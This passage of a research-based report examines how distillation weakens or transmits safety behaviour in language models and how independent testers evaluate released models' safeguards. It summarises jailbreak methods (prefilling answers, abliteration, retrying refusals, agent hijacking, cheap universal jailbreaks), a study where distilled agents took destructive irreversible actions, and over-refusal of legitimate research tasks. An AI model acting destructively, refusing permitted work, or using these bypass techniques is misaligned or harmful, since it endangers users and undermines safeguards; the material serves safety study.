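Budathoki and colleagues suggest that distillation overwrites the model's earlier training. A model may refuse partly because it has learned to associate the chat template's markers with refusal, and training on thousands of helpful answers that follow those markers may weaken the association. As evidence, they measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the direction in the model's activations that best separates them. In Gemma, this gap fell from 369 to 176 after distillation with the chat template, but only to 356 after distillation in plain format.

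Plain-format training also did damage that did not show up in the main test. When the researchers tested without the chat markers, the Gemma student trained in plain format answered 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. The Gemma student trained with the chat template answered 71.5% in the same test, so its safety loss extended beyond the format it was trained in. Budathoki and colleagues propose training in one format and deploying in another. This would be more useful to a company that controls its own service than to one that publishes weights, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can choose the format.

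One result doesn't fit the overwriting explanation well. When the student used the chat template and the teacher used the plain format, most of the loss of safety behaviour disappeared, even though the student was still trained on helpful answers that followed chat markers. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% in this setup, compared with 51.4% when both used the chat template.

### Traits that pass through data unrelated to them

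These results suggest that a student loses refusals when its training data contains none. But students can acquire traits that do not appear in their data. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiment, a teacher that had been given a preference for a particular animal generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a student on the rest, and the student came to prefer the same animal.

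Their explanation relies on the teacher and student having started as the same model. In simplified form, suppose that the student has weights $\theta_0$ and that someone made the teacher by shifting those weights slightly, to $\theta_0+\epsilon\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the direction of the change that produced the fondness for owls, say, and $\epsilon$ is its size. On any prompt $x$, the two models' outputs differ by about $\epsilon J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ records how much the output on $x$ responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by

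$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\epsilon\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\epsilon\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The last quantity cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's trait or stays where it is, but never moves away. This is true whether $x$ is about owls or arithmetic. It no longer follows if the student starts from different weights, because the same output then corresponds to different changes inside the model.

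Experiments mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different models, but much less than between identical ones. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did, and the typical increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When they differed in their initial weights and in the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

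In a further experiment, when Tang and colleagues let the student learn from the teacher's full probabilities, sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. This result is less relevant to people who copy commercial models, because they usually receive only text.

The signal in text can also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work finding that transfer depends on a few tokens that teachers with different traits would choose differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. Distillers who translate or rewrite a teacher's answers may therefore remove hidden traits unintentionally. This is not reliable, though, because Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose.

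### Hidden transfer of unsafe behaviour

Fondness for an animal is harmless, but weakened refusals are not. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers to five different degrees and had them answer harmless prompts. They trained copies of the original models on the answers and gave each student 100 harmful requests. The share of the teacher's change that reached the student is

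$$\tau=\frac{S_{\text{weakened}}-S_{\text{normal}}}{T_{\text{weakened}}-T_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $T$ is the teacher's harmful-answer rate and $S$ is the student's, with the subscript showing whether the teacher was weakened or normal.

The most weakened version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 92% of the harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student answered 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the normal teacher, so $\tau$ was 54/88, or 0.61. Llama-2-7B showed a threshold instead, with the student answering only 5% of harmful requests when its teacher answered 45%, but 25% when its teacher answered 94%.

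Konig and colleagues did not test whether disturbing the teacher randomly would have a similar effect, so some of the transfer may have come from the disturbance itself. The students of normal teachers, which had trained entirely on harmless prompts, answered only 2% and 6% of the harmful requests, almost the same as their teachers.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) looked for the same effect in agents, which are models that act through software tools. The researchers made a teacher model prone to deleting things by training it on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless jobs, such as reading files, and the researchers discarded any that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool.

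A copy of the original model was trained on the remaining plans and then given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or take a milder step. Its first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A second model checked the plans for any hint of deletion and found only one more to remove in 1,200. Removing it did not reduce the effect.

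Some of that increase came from the training format. The plans were short and went straight to an action, so students learned to act without investigating. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues used a control teacher trained on the same tasks but with reversible actions. Its student chose destruction first in 6.9% of trials. They also built an environment where the agent could investigate before acting and where its actions took effect. In it, the biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

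The size of the effect is very uncertain, because three training runs of the main experiment gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Results were weaker when the teacher and student came from different model families. With a Llama teacher and Qwen students, the average rose by 9.3 points, but one of the three students was less destructive than the original Qwen.

The filtered plans were also less ordinary than they looked. They averaged between 9 and 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model's, and a simple classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teacher's, so the selection of remaining jobs may have carried information about the habit. Larger models showed the effect even though the filter kept most of their plans.

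Caution can also pass from teacher to student. In trials that required deletion, a student of the teacher that favoured reversible actions chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The filter had not removed reversible actions from the plans used for training, so this may be ordinary imitation.

### Why safety is lost in some cases and unsafe traits pass in others

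Distillation can thus erase a safety habit and transmit an unsafe one even when the data shows neither. This is partly because a model refuses only when someone makes a harmful request, and a dataset of mathematics or programming problems contains few of those, whereas a fondness for owls or a general readiness to delete files can influence the teacher's choices in any setting. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of that behaviour. The researchers caution that the teacher had learned the behaviour less firmly, so the result is only suggestive.

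Most of the experiments that found strong hidden transfer used a teacher and a student that began as the same model. An outside company that trains its own model on text from Claude lacks those shared starting weights, so hidden transfer is unlikely to pass on much of Claude's caution or many of its hidden faults. Hidden transfer is more of a concern for developers who train one copy of an open-weight model on the outputs of another. The algebra applies equally to good and bad traits, so a teacher with an unusually strong tendency to refuse should pass some of that tendency to a copy of itself.

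A student seems to lose more of its earlier training when the new text differs more from what it would have written anyway. Konig's control students, trained on the outputs of a model identical to themselves, lost almost nothing. Budathoki's students learned from human-written answers and a larger model's probabilities, and several lost much more. R1's students had to adopt an entirely new style of long reasoning, and their internal activations changed greatly. These studies used different models and tests, and none of them varied how much the training text differed from the student's own writing while keeping everything else fixed.

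These findings suggest that when a company distils programming skill from a rival's model, its own model will pick up few of the rival's refusals and may lose some it already had. That fits Anthropic's milder claim, that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain safeguards, better than its claim that they lack them.

### From small students to commercial models

The student models in these experiments were much smaller than leading commercial models. The most detailed work on shared starting weights used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and Budathoki's students had 2 or 3 billion, while Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. Dang and colleagues found that destructive choices rose by 34 points in an 8B model, 29 in a 14B model and 16 in a 32B model. The effect may shrink with size, but the 8B model was a Llama and the other two were Qwen models, so the comparison is weak. Budathoki,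 Konig and Dang also trained their students by adding a small set of adjustable weights, whereas a large developer may retrain the whole model.

Developers of commercial models usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and they may add safety training. Either step could also restore lost refusals or weaken them further, so a test of the finished product measures the combined effect of distillation and everything after it. To isolate the effect of distillation, an outside researcher would need the model from just before and just after it, and companies seldom publish both.

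A harmful-answer rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A 3B model that agrees to help with a weapon may give instructions that don't work, while a much more capable model could do more damage even if it answers fewer harmful requests. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. After distillation with the chat template, Budathoki's Llama student answered 5.0% of the requests in one public test set, AdvBench, and 39.8% of those in HarmBench, so a developer who ran only AdvBench would have seen little wrong.

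## Experiments on passing safety training to another model deliberately

A student model trained only on a teacher model's programming answers has little chance to learn refusals. A developer who wanted the student to learn them could send the teacher harmful requests and train the student on the replies. Failure would suggest that safety training spreads slowly because it is hard to copy, while success would make it more likely that few developers try to copy it. In experiments so far, the outcome depends heavily on whose answers the student learns from.

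### Imitating a teacher's refusals

The simplest method teaches refusal like any other skill, by fine-tuning one model on another's replies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its replies to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, taken from a public set designed to draw out unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned three models that already had some safety training to reproduce those replies. They tested the models on 3,150 harmful prompts from a different set, with GPT-4o as the judge. Six of the test's ten languages did not appear in the training prompts.

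On this test o1-mini had a harmful-answer rate of 3.1%. The students moved away from that figure, not towards it:

| Student | Harmful-answer rate before | After imitating all replies | After imitating plain refusals only | Maths score before | After all replies | After plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
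| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, Llama's small rise was not statistically significant, but the other two rises were. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became more harmful, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

The best-supported explanation is that a third of o1-mini's replies were borderline. For example, it discussed a controversial piece of history, or played along with part of an unsafe role-play while avoiding the dangerous part. Zhang and colleagues think such examples make safe and unsafe replies harder to tell apart for a student that copies the wording without the judgement behind it. They also suspect that students magnify the teacher's occasional mistakes, and that narrow training overwrites the student's existing safety training.

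To fix this, they removed the borderline replies and trained only on the plain refusals. Llama and Qwen then ended up safer than they had started, though Gemma did not. This supports the first explanation, but the trimmed dataset was also smaller, which may have reduced the overwriting. The loss in maths remained. The scores also don't measure whether the students had begun to refuse harmless questions, an obvious risk of training only on refusals.

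### Imitating the reasoning behind a refusal

A plain refusal shows a student that one request was unacceptable but not why. OpenAI's method of deliberative alignment adds the reasons:

1. The developer writes a safety policy for each kind of harm and sorts the training prompts by kind.
2. A reasoning model receives each prompt together with the relevant policy, works out in writing how the policy applies, and answers.
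3. A guard model or similar scorer rejects the bad answers.
4. The developer deletes the policy from the stored examples and trains the student to produce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone.
5. Reinforcement learning often follows.

OpenAI's version of deliberative alignment trains a model on its own reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested whether the method also works between different models, using seven teachers and six students. Six of the teachers were models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models are not especially safe themselves, but in this experiment they were given the safety policy, and a guard model discarded their failed responses.

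The table gives results for three of the students. Each harmful-answer rate is the average over three test sets, before any reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Maths score of Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.5% | 31.7% | 35.0% | – |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 19.3% | 17.3% | 17.5% | 24.0% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 20.8% | 23.0% | 17.7% | 65.6% |
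| R1 student, Llama 8B | 12.8% | 22.5% | 9.1% | 43.1% |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 36.6% | 21.7% | 13.6% | 73.0% |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 26.3% | 30.6% | 18.8% | 76.7% |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 43.2% | 27.4% | 18.0% | 67.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.5% | 37.3% | 47.9% | 36.3% |

Most combinations made the student safer, some by a lot. But the small Llama model improved with an 8B teacher and became twice as harmful with a 70B one. Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training prompts, so neither a teacher's size nor its own safety predicted how safe its students would become. Pathmanathan and Huang do not explain the pattern.

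The smallest teacher produced the version of Qwen2.5-7B that was safest and worst at maths. Part of that safety may come from incompetence, since a model that reasons badly may fail to write anything harmful.

Even the improved students were inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang collected eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had first drawn a harmful answer drew mostly safe ones. The student's internal activations were also closer to those of the starting model when it gave harmful answers, which suggests that the old behaviour persists alongside the new. The researchers therefore had the student generate eight answers and return the one least like the starting model's. This reduced harmful-answer rates by 28% to 35% in relative terms, but it requires generating eight times as much text and lowered scores in maths and general knowledge by roughly a tenth. It also works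 only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it.

The training seems to teach models more than memorised refusals. In a test where an attacking model rewrote its request after each failure, the training reduced the attacker's success rate from 68% to 18% against Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% against the small Llama model.

### Having the student write its own refusals

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside teacher. It is based on the idea that a model which complies with harmful requests may still be able to recognise them. The researchers take harmful prompts from a public set and, in an instruction before each one, tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal. It also answers harmless prompts, without the instruction, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The researchers discard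 any response that Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, classifies as unsafe. They then remove the instruction and train the model on its own remaining answers.

Their argument for using the model's own answers rests on a short piece of mathematics. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the student's present probabilities over possible answers, $\alpha$ the share of its answers that pass the filter, and $p^{+}$ its probabilities over the passing answers alone. Let $r$ be the probabilities of any source of training answers that all pass the filter. Then

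$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when they match. The first term is the change that safety itself requires. If only one answer in ten passes, it is about 2.3, whoever writes the examples. The second term is the extra change from learning somebody else's way of writing, and it vanishes only if the examples are the student's own passing answers. The refusal instruction spoils this slightly, because it alters which safe answers the student writes, but without it a compliant model would produce few refusals to learn from.

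Some experiments link a smaller change to better reasoning, but it is no guarantee. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safe answers written by an R1 student of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also attributes lost reasoning ability to the mismatch between teacher and student, and proposes rewriting the teacher's examples to suit the student.

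The next table compares ThinkSafe with SafeChain, a public set of about 40,000 examples written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The harmful-answer rates are from HarmBench, and the reasoning scores are averages across four maths and science tests.

| Student | Harmful-answer rate before | After SafeChain | After ThinkSafe | Reasoning before | After SafeChain | After ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
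| R1 student, 1.5B | 67.3% | 59.3% | 53.0% | 53.8 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
| R1 student, 7B | 57.0% | 51.0% | 40.2% | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| R1 student, 8B | 52.3% | 44.5% | 27.1% | 67.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% | 58.6% | 40.4% | 45.0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 43.7% | 9.6% | 74.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.2% | 9.1% | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.7% | 42.9% | 10.5% | 82.7 | 79.8 | 82.9 |

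SafeChain made the R1 students safer and the larger Qwen3 models less safe. Together with the o1-mini results, this suggests that another model's safe answers help a student with weak refusals but can make a student that already refuses fairly well less safe. After ThinkSafe, every model answered fewer harmful requests, though the R1 students still answered 27% to 53% of them. With STAR-1, a rival dataset, the 8B R1 student did better, answering 21.3%. But its reasoning score fell to 64.5, and it refused 12% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe.

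Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for answers a guard model judged safe. ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours, including the time to write the examples, and reinforcement learning took 21.3. The average failure rate, which counts both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts, was 29.7% for ThinkSafe and 37.0% for reinforcement learning. ThinkSafe's reasoning score was slightly lower, at 44.0 against 45.7. The claim that ThinkSafe matches or beats reinforcement learning in a seventh of the time is therefore fair for safety on this model, but it comes from a single comparison on the smallest model they tested.

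Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training examples and graded the results, so the students may have learned to satisfy that classifier. Lee and colleagues repeated the work with a different guard model as the filter and got almost the same grades, which makes that explanation less likely.

A separate trial raises a more serious doubt. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, reran ThinkSafe while adjusting all the weights. Qwen3-8B's rate on HarmBench fell to 0.8%, but the model refused 14.9% of one set of harmless prompts, up from 0.5%. Reasoning scores fell in all five models, by 0.7 to 7.4 points. Fu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results suggest that how much ThinkSafe weakens reasoning and increases refusals of harmless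 prompts depends on how a developer runs the training.

In their own method, the student writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the same model, given a refusal instruction, supplies a correction at every token. This concentrates the training on the first few words, which usually determine whether the model refuses or complies. Reasoning scores averaged 3 points higher than with ThinkSafe. The method is slow because the student must keep writing new answers throughout training. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the computation needed to generate those answers by about half and updating the model on only about 2% of the tokens, with models of up to 32B parameters.

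### What it costs compared with copying a capability

Restoring refusals takes little data and computing. The rival methods in Lee and colleagues' comparison used between 400 and 40,000 examples, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 to teach its student models to reason. The ThinkSafe run took three hours on two graphics processors. Copying a capability can also be cheap. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 post by the NovaSky Team titled *Sky-T1: Train your own o1 preview model within $450*. A developer who can afford to copy a capability can therefore probably afford to restore refusals as well.

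The larger difference is in what the developer gets for the money. Distilling maths makes a model better at maths, while adding refusals usually leaves the maths score unchanged at best, and may lower it by several points and annoy customers whose harmless questions the model now declines. The developer also has to test the model on both harmful and harmless prompts, because the procedures described here can make it safer or more dangerous depending on which teacher is paired with which student.

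Technical difficulty is therefore a good explanation for why a company can't count on getting a particular commercial model's refusals by imitating it. But it doesn't explain well why a company that builds on an open-weight model with some safety training would leave that training weakened by its own fine-tuning, since public prompts and a public guard model can restore much of what was lost. More likely, the company never checked or didn't think the work worth doing. ThinkSafe revives safety training that a model already has, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may not work on a model that never had any. Nobody in these studies tried ThinkSafe on a model close to the size of Kimi K2.5.

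### Repeated attempts

These experiments mostly measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a single request. Fu and colleagues also tried each of 159 harmful requests with a range of jailbreaks, which are prompts people have written to get around refusals, and counted how many requests succeeded at least once. After ThinkSafe, only 1.4% of individual attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded, but 90.6% of the requests succeeded at least once. With Fu and colleagues' own method, the figures were 0.7% and 61.6%.

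A laboratory that runs its own service also has guard models and monitoring to defend against an attacker this persistent, but a student model does not inherit them. Someone attacking a student model on a private machine can try every jailbreak in the collection without alerting anyone.

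## Independent tests of the safeguards in released models

The experiments on distillation and refusal training used mostly small models that researchers had altered themselves. Government institutes, nonprofits and companies also test the models that developers release. Their results show how much protection an attacker faces, but not which stage of training produced it. Many of the tests from 2026 concern hacking, a skill at which open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones.

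### How far open-weight models trail in capability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025, and its hacking skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February 2026.

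The gap looks smaller on some tests than on others. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a test of translating programs into another programming language, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

The British government's institute, AISI, estimates from two kinds of test that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was comparable to the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company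 Irregular also places the model near GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but finds it less reliable.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and the two governments tested it together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting offensive work in these tests.

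### Two tests of GLM-5.2 that seem to disagree

The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's results were more mixed.

| Tester | Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak |
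| CAISI | 10 long tasks in which the model builds an attack on a known software flaw | Never refused |
| CAISI | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did |
| SaferAI | Offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses | Never refused |

Most of the disagreement comes from the wording of the tasks. CAISI's 30 requests stated a bad purpose, so a model could recognise them from the text alone. In the longer tasks, the model received a flawed version of the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code and the patch that fixes it, with instructions to build the most powerful attack it could. A security researcher might do the same to find out how serious the flaw is. As with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, nothing in the task shows whether the person asking is a criminal.

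SaferAI's hacking result agrees with CAISI's on the longer tasks. The biology results are harder to reconcile, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive questions. SaferAI's biology tasks may have looked more like ordinary research. CAISI's biology test also measures only whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct.

CAISI also accessed the models differently. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any screening that Z.ai applies to its own service. It tested the safeguards of the US models in their public versions, including any classifiers their developers run around them. The comparison is realistic for an attacker, who would meet those classifiers when using Claude but not when using a downloaded GLM. But it exaggerates any difference in how well the developers trained their models to refuse, because the US models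 had extra protection.

The same problem affects SaferAI's comparison with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The refusals could have come from the model, from a classifier or from both.

A model can refuse many requests and still have poor safeguards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as hazardous work.

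GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for a user. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

GLM-5.2's results fit the private-cost explanation, because hijacking harms the customer who is using the agent, whereas help with a cyberattack mostly harms strangers. But this is only one model, and its resistance to hijacking may be a by-product of better training in following its user's instructions.

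### What someone with the weights can remove

All of these tests attack a model through its prompts, but someone who has the weights can also change the model itself. AISI says that refusal training is often easy to reverse with access to the weights. One method, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing and removes it. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

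AISI did not need to alter the models it tested, because their safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved working out, without the source code, how a program operates. AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. Retrying is also cheap, since on tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

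Another method is to write the first words of the model's answer, without changing the weights. A model tends to continue the text it is given, so if its answer begins by agreeing to help, it is likely to go on helping. Li and colleagues found that this raised the harmful-answer rate of Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, from 0.6% to 96.5% in the Huawei tests that also covered DeepSeek-R1's students. Anyone running a downloaded model can do this because they control all the text it receives, whereas a company that sells access over the internet can decide whether to allow it.

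Li and colleagues tried a similar attack on several commercial services, with these results on the AdvBench test set:

| Model | Harmful-answer rate without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, using its option to begin the answer | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
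| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In response to the attack, Grok's service returned error messages from a separate safety system, while GPT-5.2 and Claude mostly refused. The table therefore compares whole services and can't show how the models would behave if somebody else ran them. It does show that keeping the weights private protects a model only if the service around it is also secure.

### Safe open models and weak closed ones

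Not all open-weight models do badly on safety tests, so openness alone doesn't determine how safe a model is. Li and colleagues ranked 32 open-weight models. For each model, they took the harmful-answer rate under the most effective of their added attacks on each of five test sets, then averaged the five rates. The three safest models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Google's Gemma 3 was the third-safest family, after GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next.

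Newer models from several developers were also safer than their predecessors. Qwen models released in July and September 2025 were clearly safer than earlier ones, and Li and colleagues saw a similar trend in Z.ai's GLM family and in models from the French company Mistral. A Mistral model from December 2025 had a harmful-answer rate 40.2% lower than one from September 2023. In most families, larger models were less safe than smaller ones, so size did not explain the ranking.

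The progress was uneven. Seed-OSS-36B, GLM-4.5-Air and Huawei's own openPangu-Embedded-7B, all from the second half of 2025, were less safe than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year old. GPT-OSS-120B was among the safest models, but when it answered without its long reasoning, the strongest version of the attack that begins the model's answer for it raised its harmful-answer rate on AdvBench to 35.2%, while the rate stayed at zero with the reasoning. The ranking contains no models from 2026 and none as large as Kimi K2.5, so it can't show whether the trend has continued in the models that now matter most.

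HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University, scores open and closed models out of 1, with higher scores being better. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results as of November 2025. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.91, the same as Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.87, higher than xAI's closed Grok-4 at 0.84. Two closed models scored highest, GPT-5 at 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.97. These averages understate the differences in refusals, because one of the five tests measures social bias and most models do well on the easier tests. On HarmBench alone, scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5.

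The nonprofit FAR.AI found an even wider range among closed models. It built software that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It searched for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. It found hundreds in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

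FAR.AI measures a model's security by the estimated cost of finding one such attack with its software. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its software would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. It held back some of its attacks, and says an expert could find far more jailbreaks in some models.

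An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the job, whether it is open or closed. A closed model's developer, though, can still repair its safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that some models' scores changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies were adjusting the safeguards around them. SecureBio also found the strongest biology safeguards in a handful of closed models, but it warns that these offer little practical security if permissive open-weight models are just as capable.

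The security company Gray Swan runs one of the largest continuing comparisons of model safeguards. Its researchers write the tests, keep the questions private, test new models and publish the results. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contained 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. The chemical and biological weapons tests each covered 54 models and measured the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would succeed. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts succeeded on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both models are closed, so safeguards differ considerably even among developers of closed models.

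Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate among 24 models. The highest rate was 11.4%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which belongs to a family that Nvidia publishes with open weights. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 3% chance of breaking the first model and a 70% chance of breaking the second. These two extremes can't establish a general gap between open and closed models. Gray Swan sells safety services to AI companies, so it benefits when customers worry about the weaknesses it measures. It also keeps the questions private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check its results.

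### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws and considered it too capable to release immediately. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

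The delay shows that an open-weight developer may give something up for safety, but the developer could only partly protect people who downloaded the model. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release.

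Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the released model and report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude and competes with Z.ai. The comparison also has the same limitation as CAISI's if Claude had classifiers around it and GLM-5.3 did not. Even so, a success rate of at least 64% suggests that two weeks of extra work left GLM-5.3's own refusals weak.

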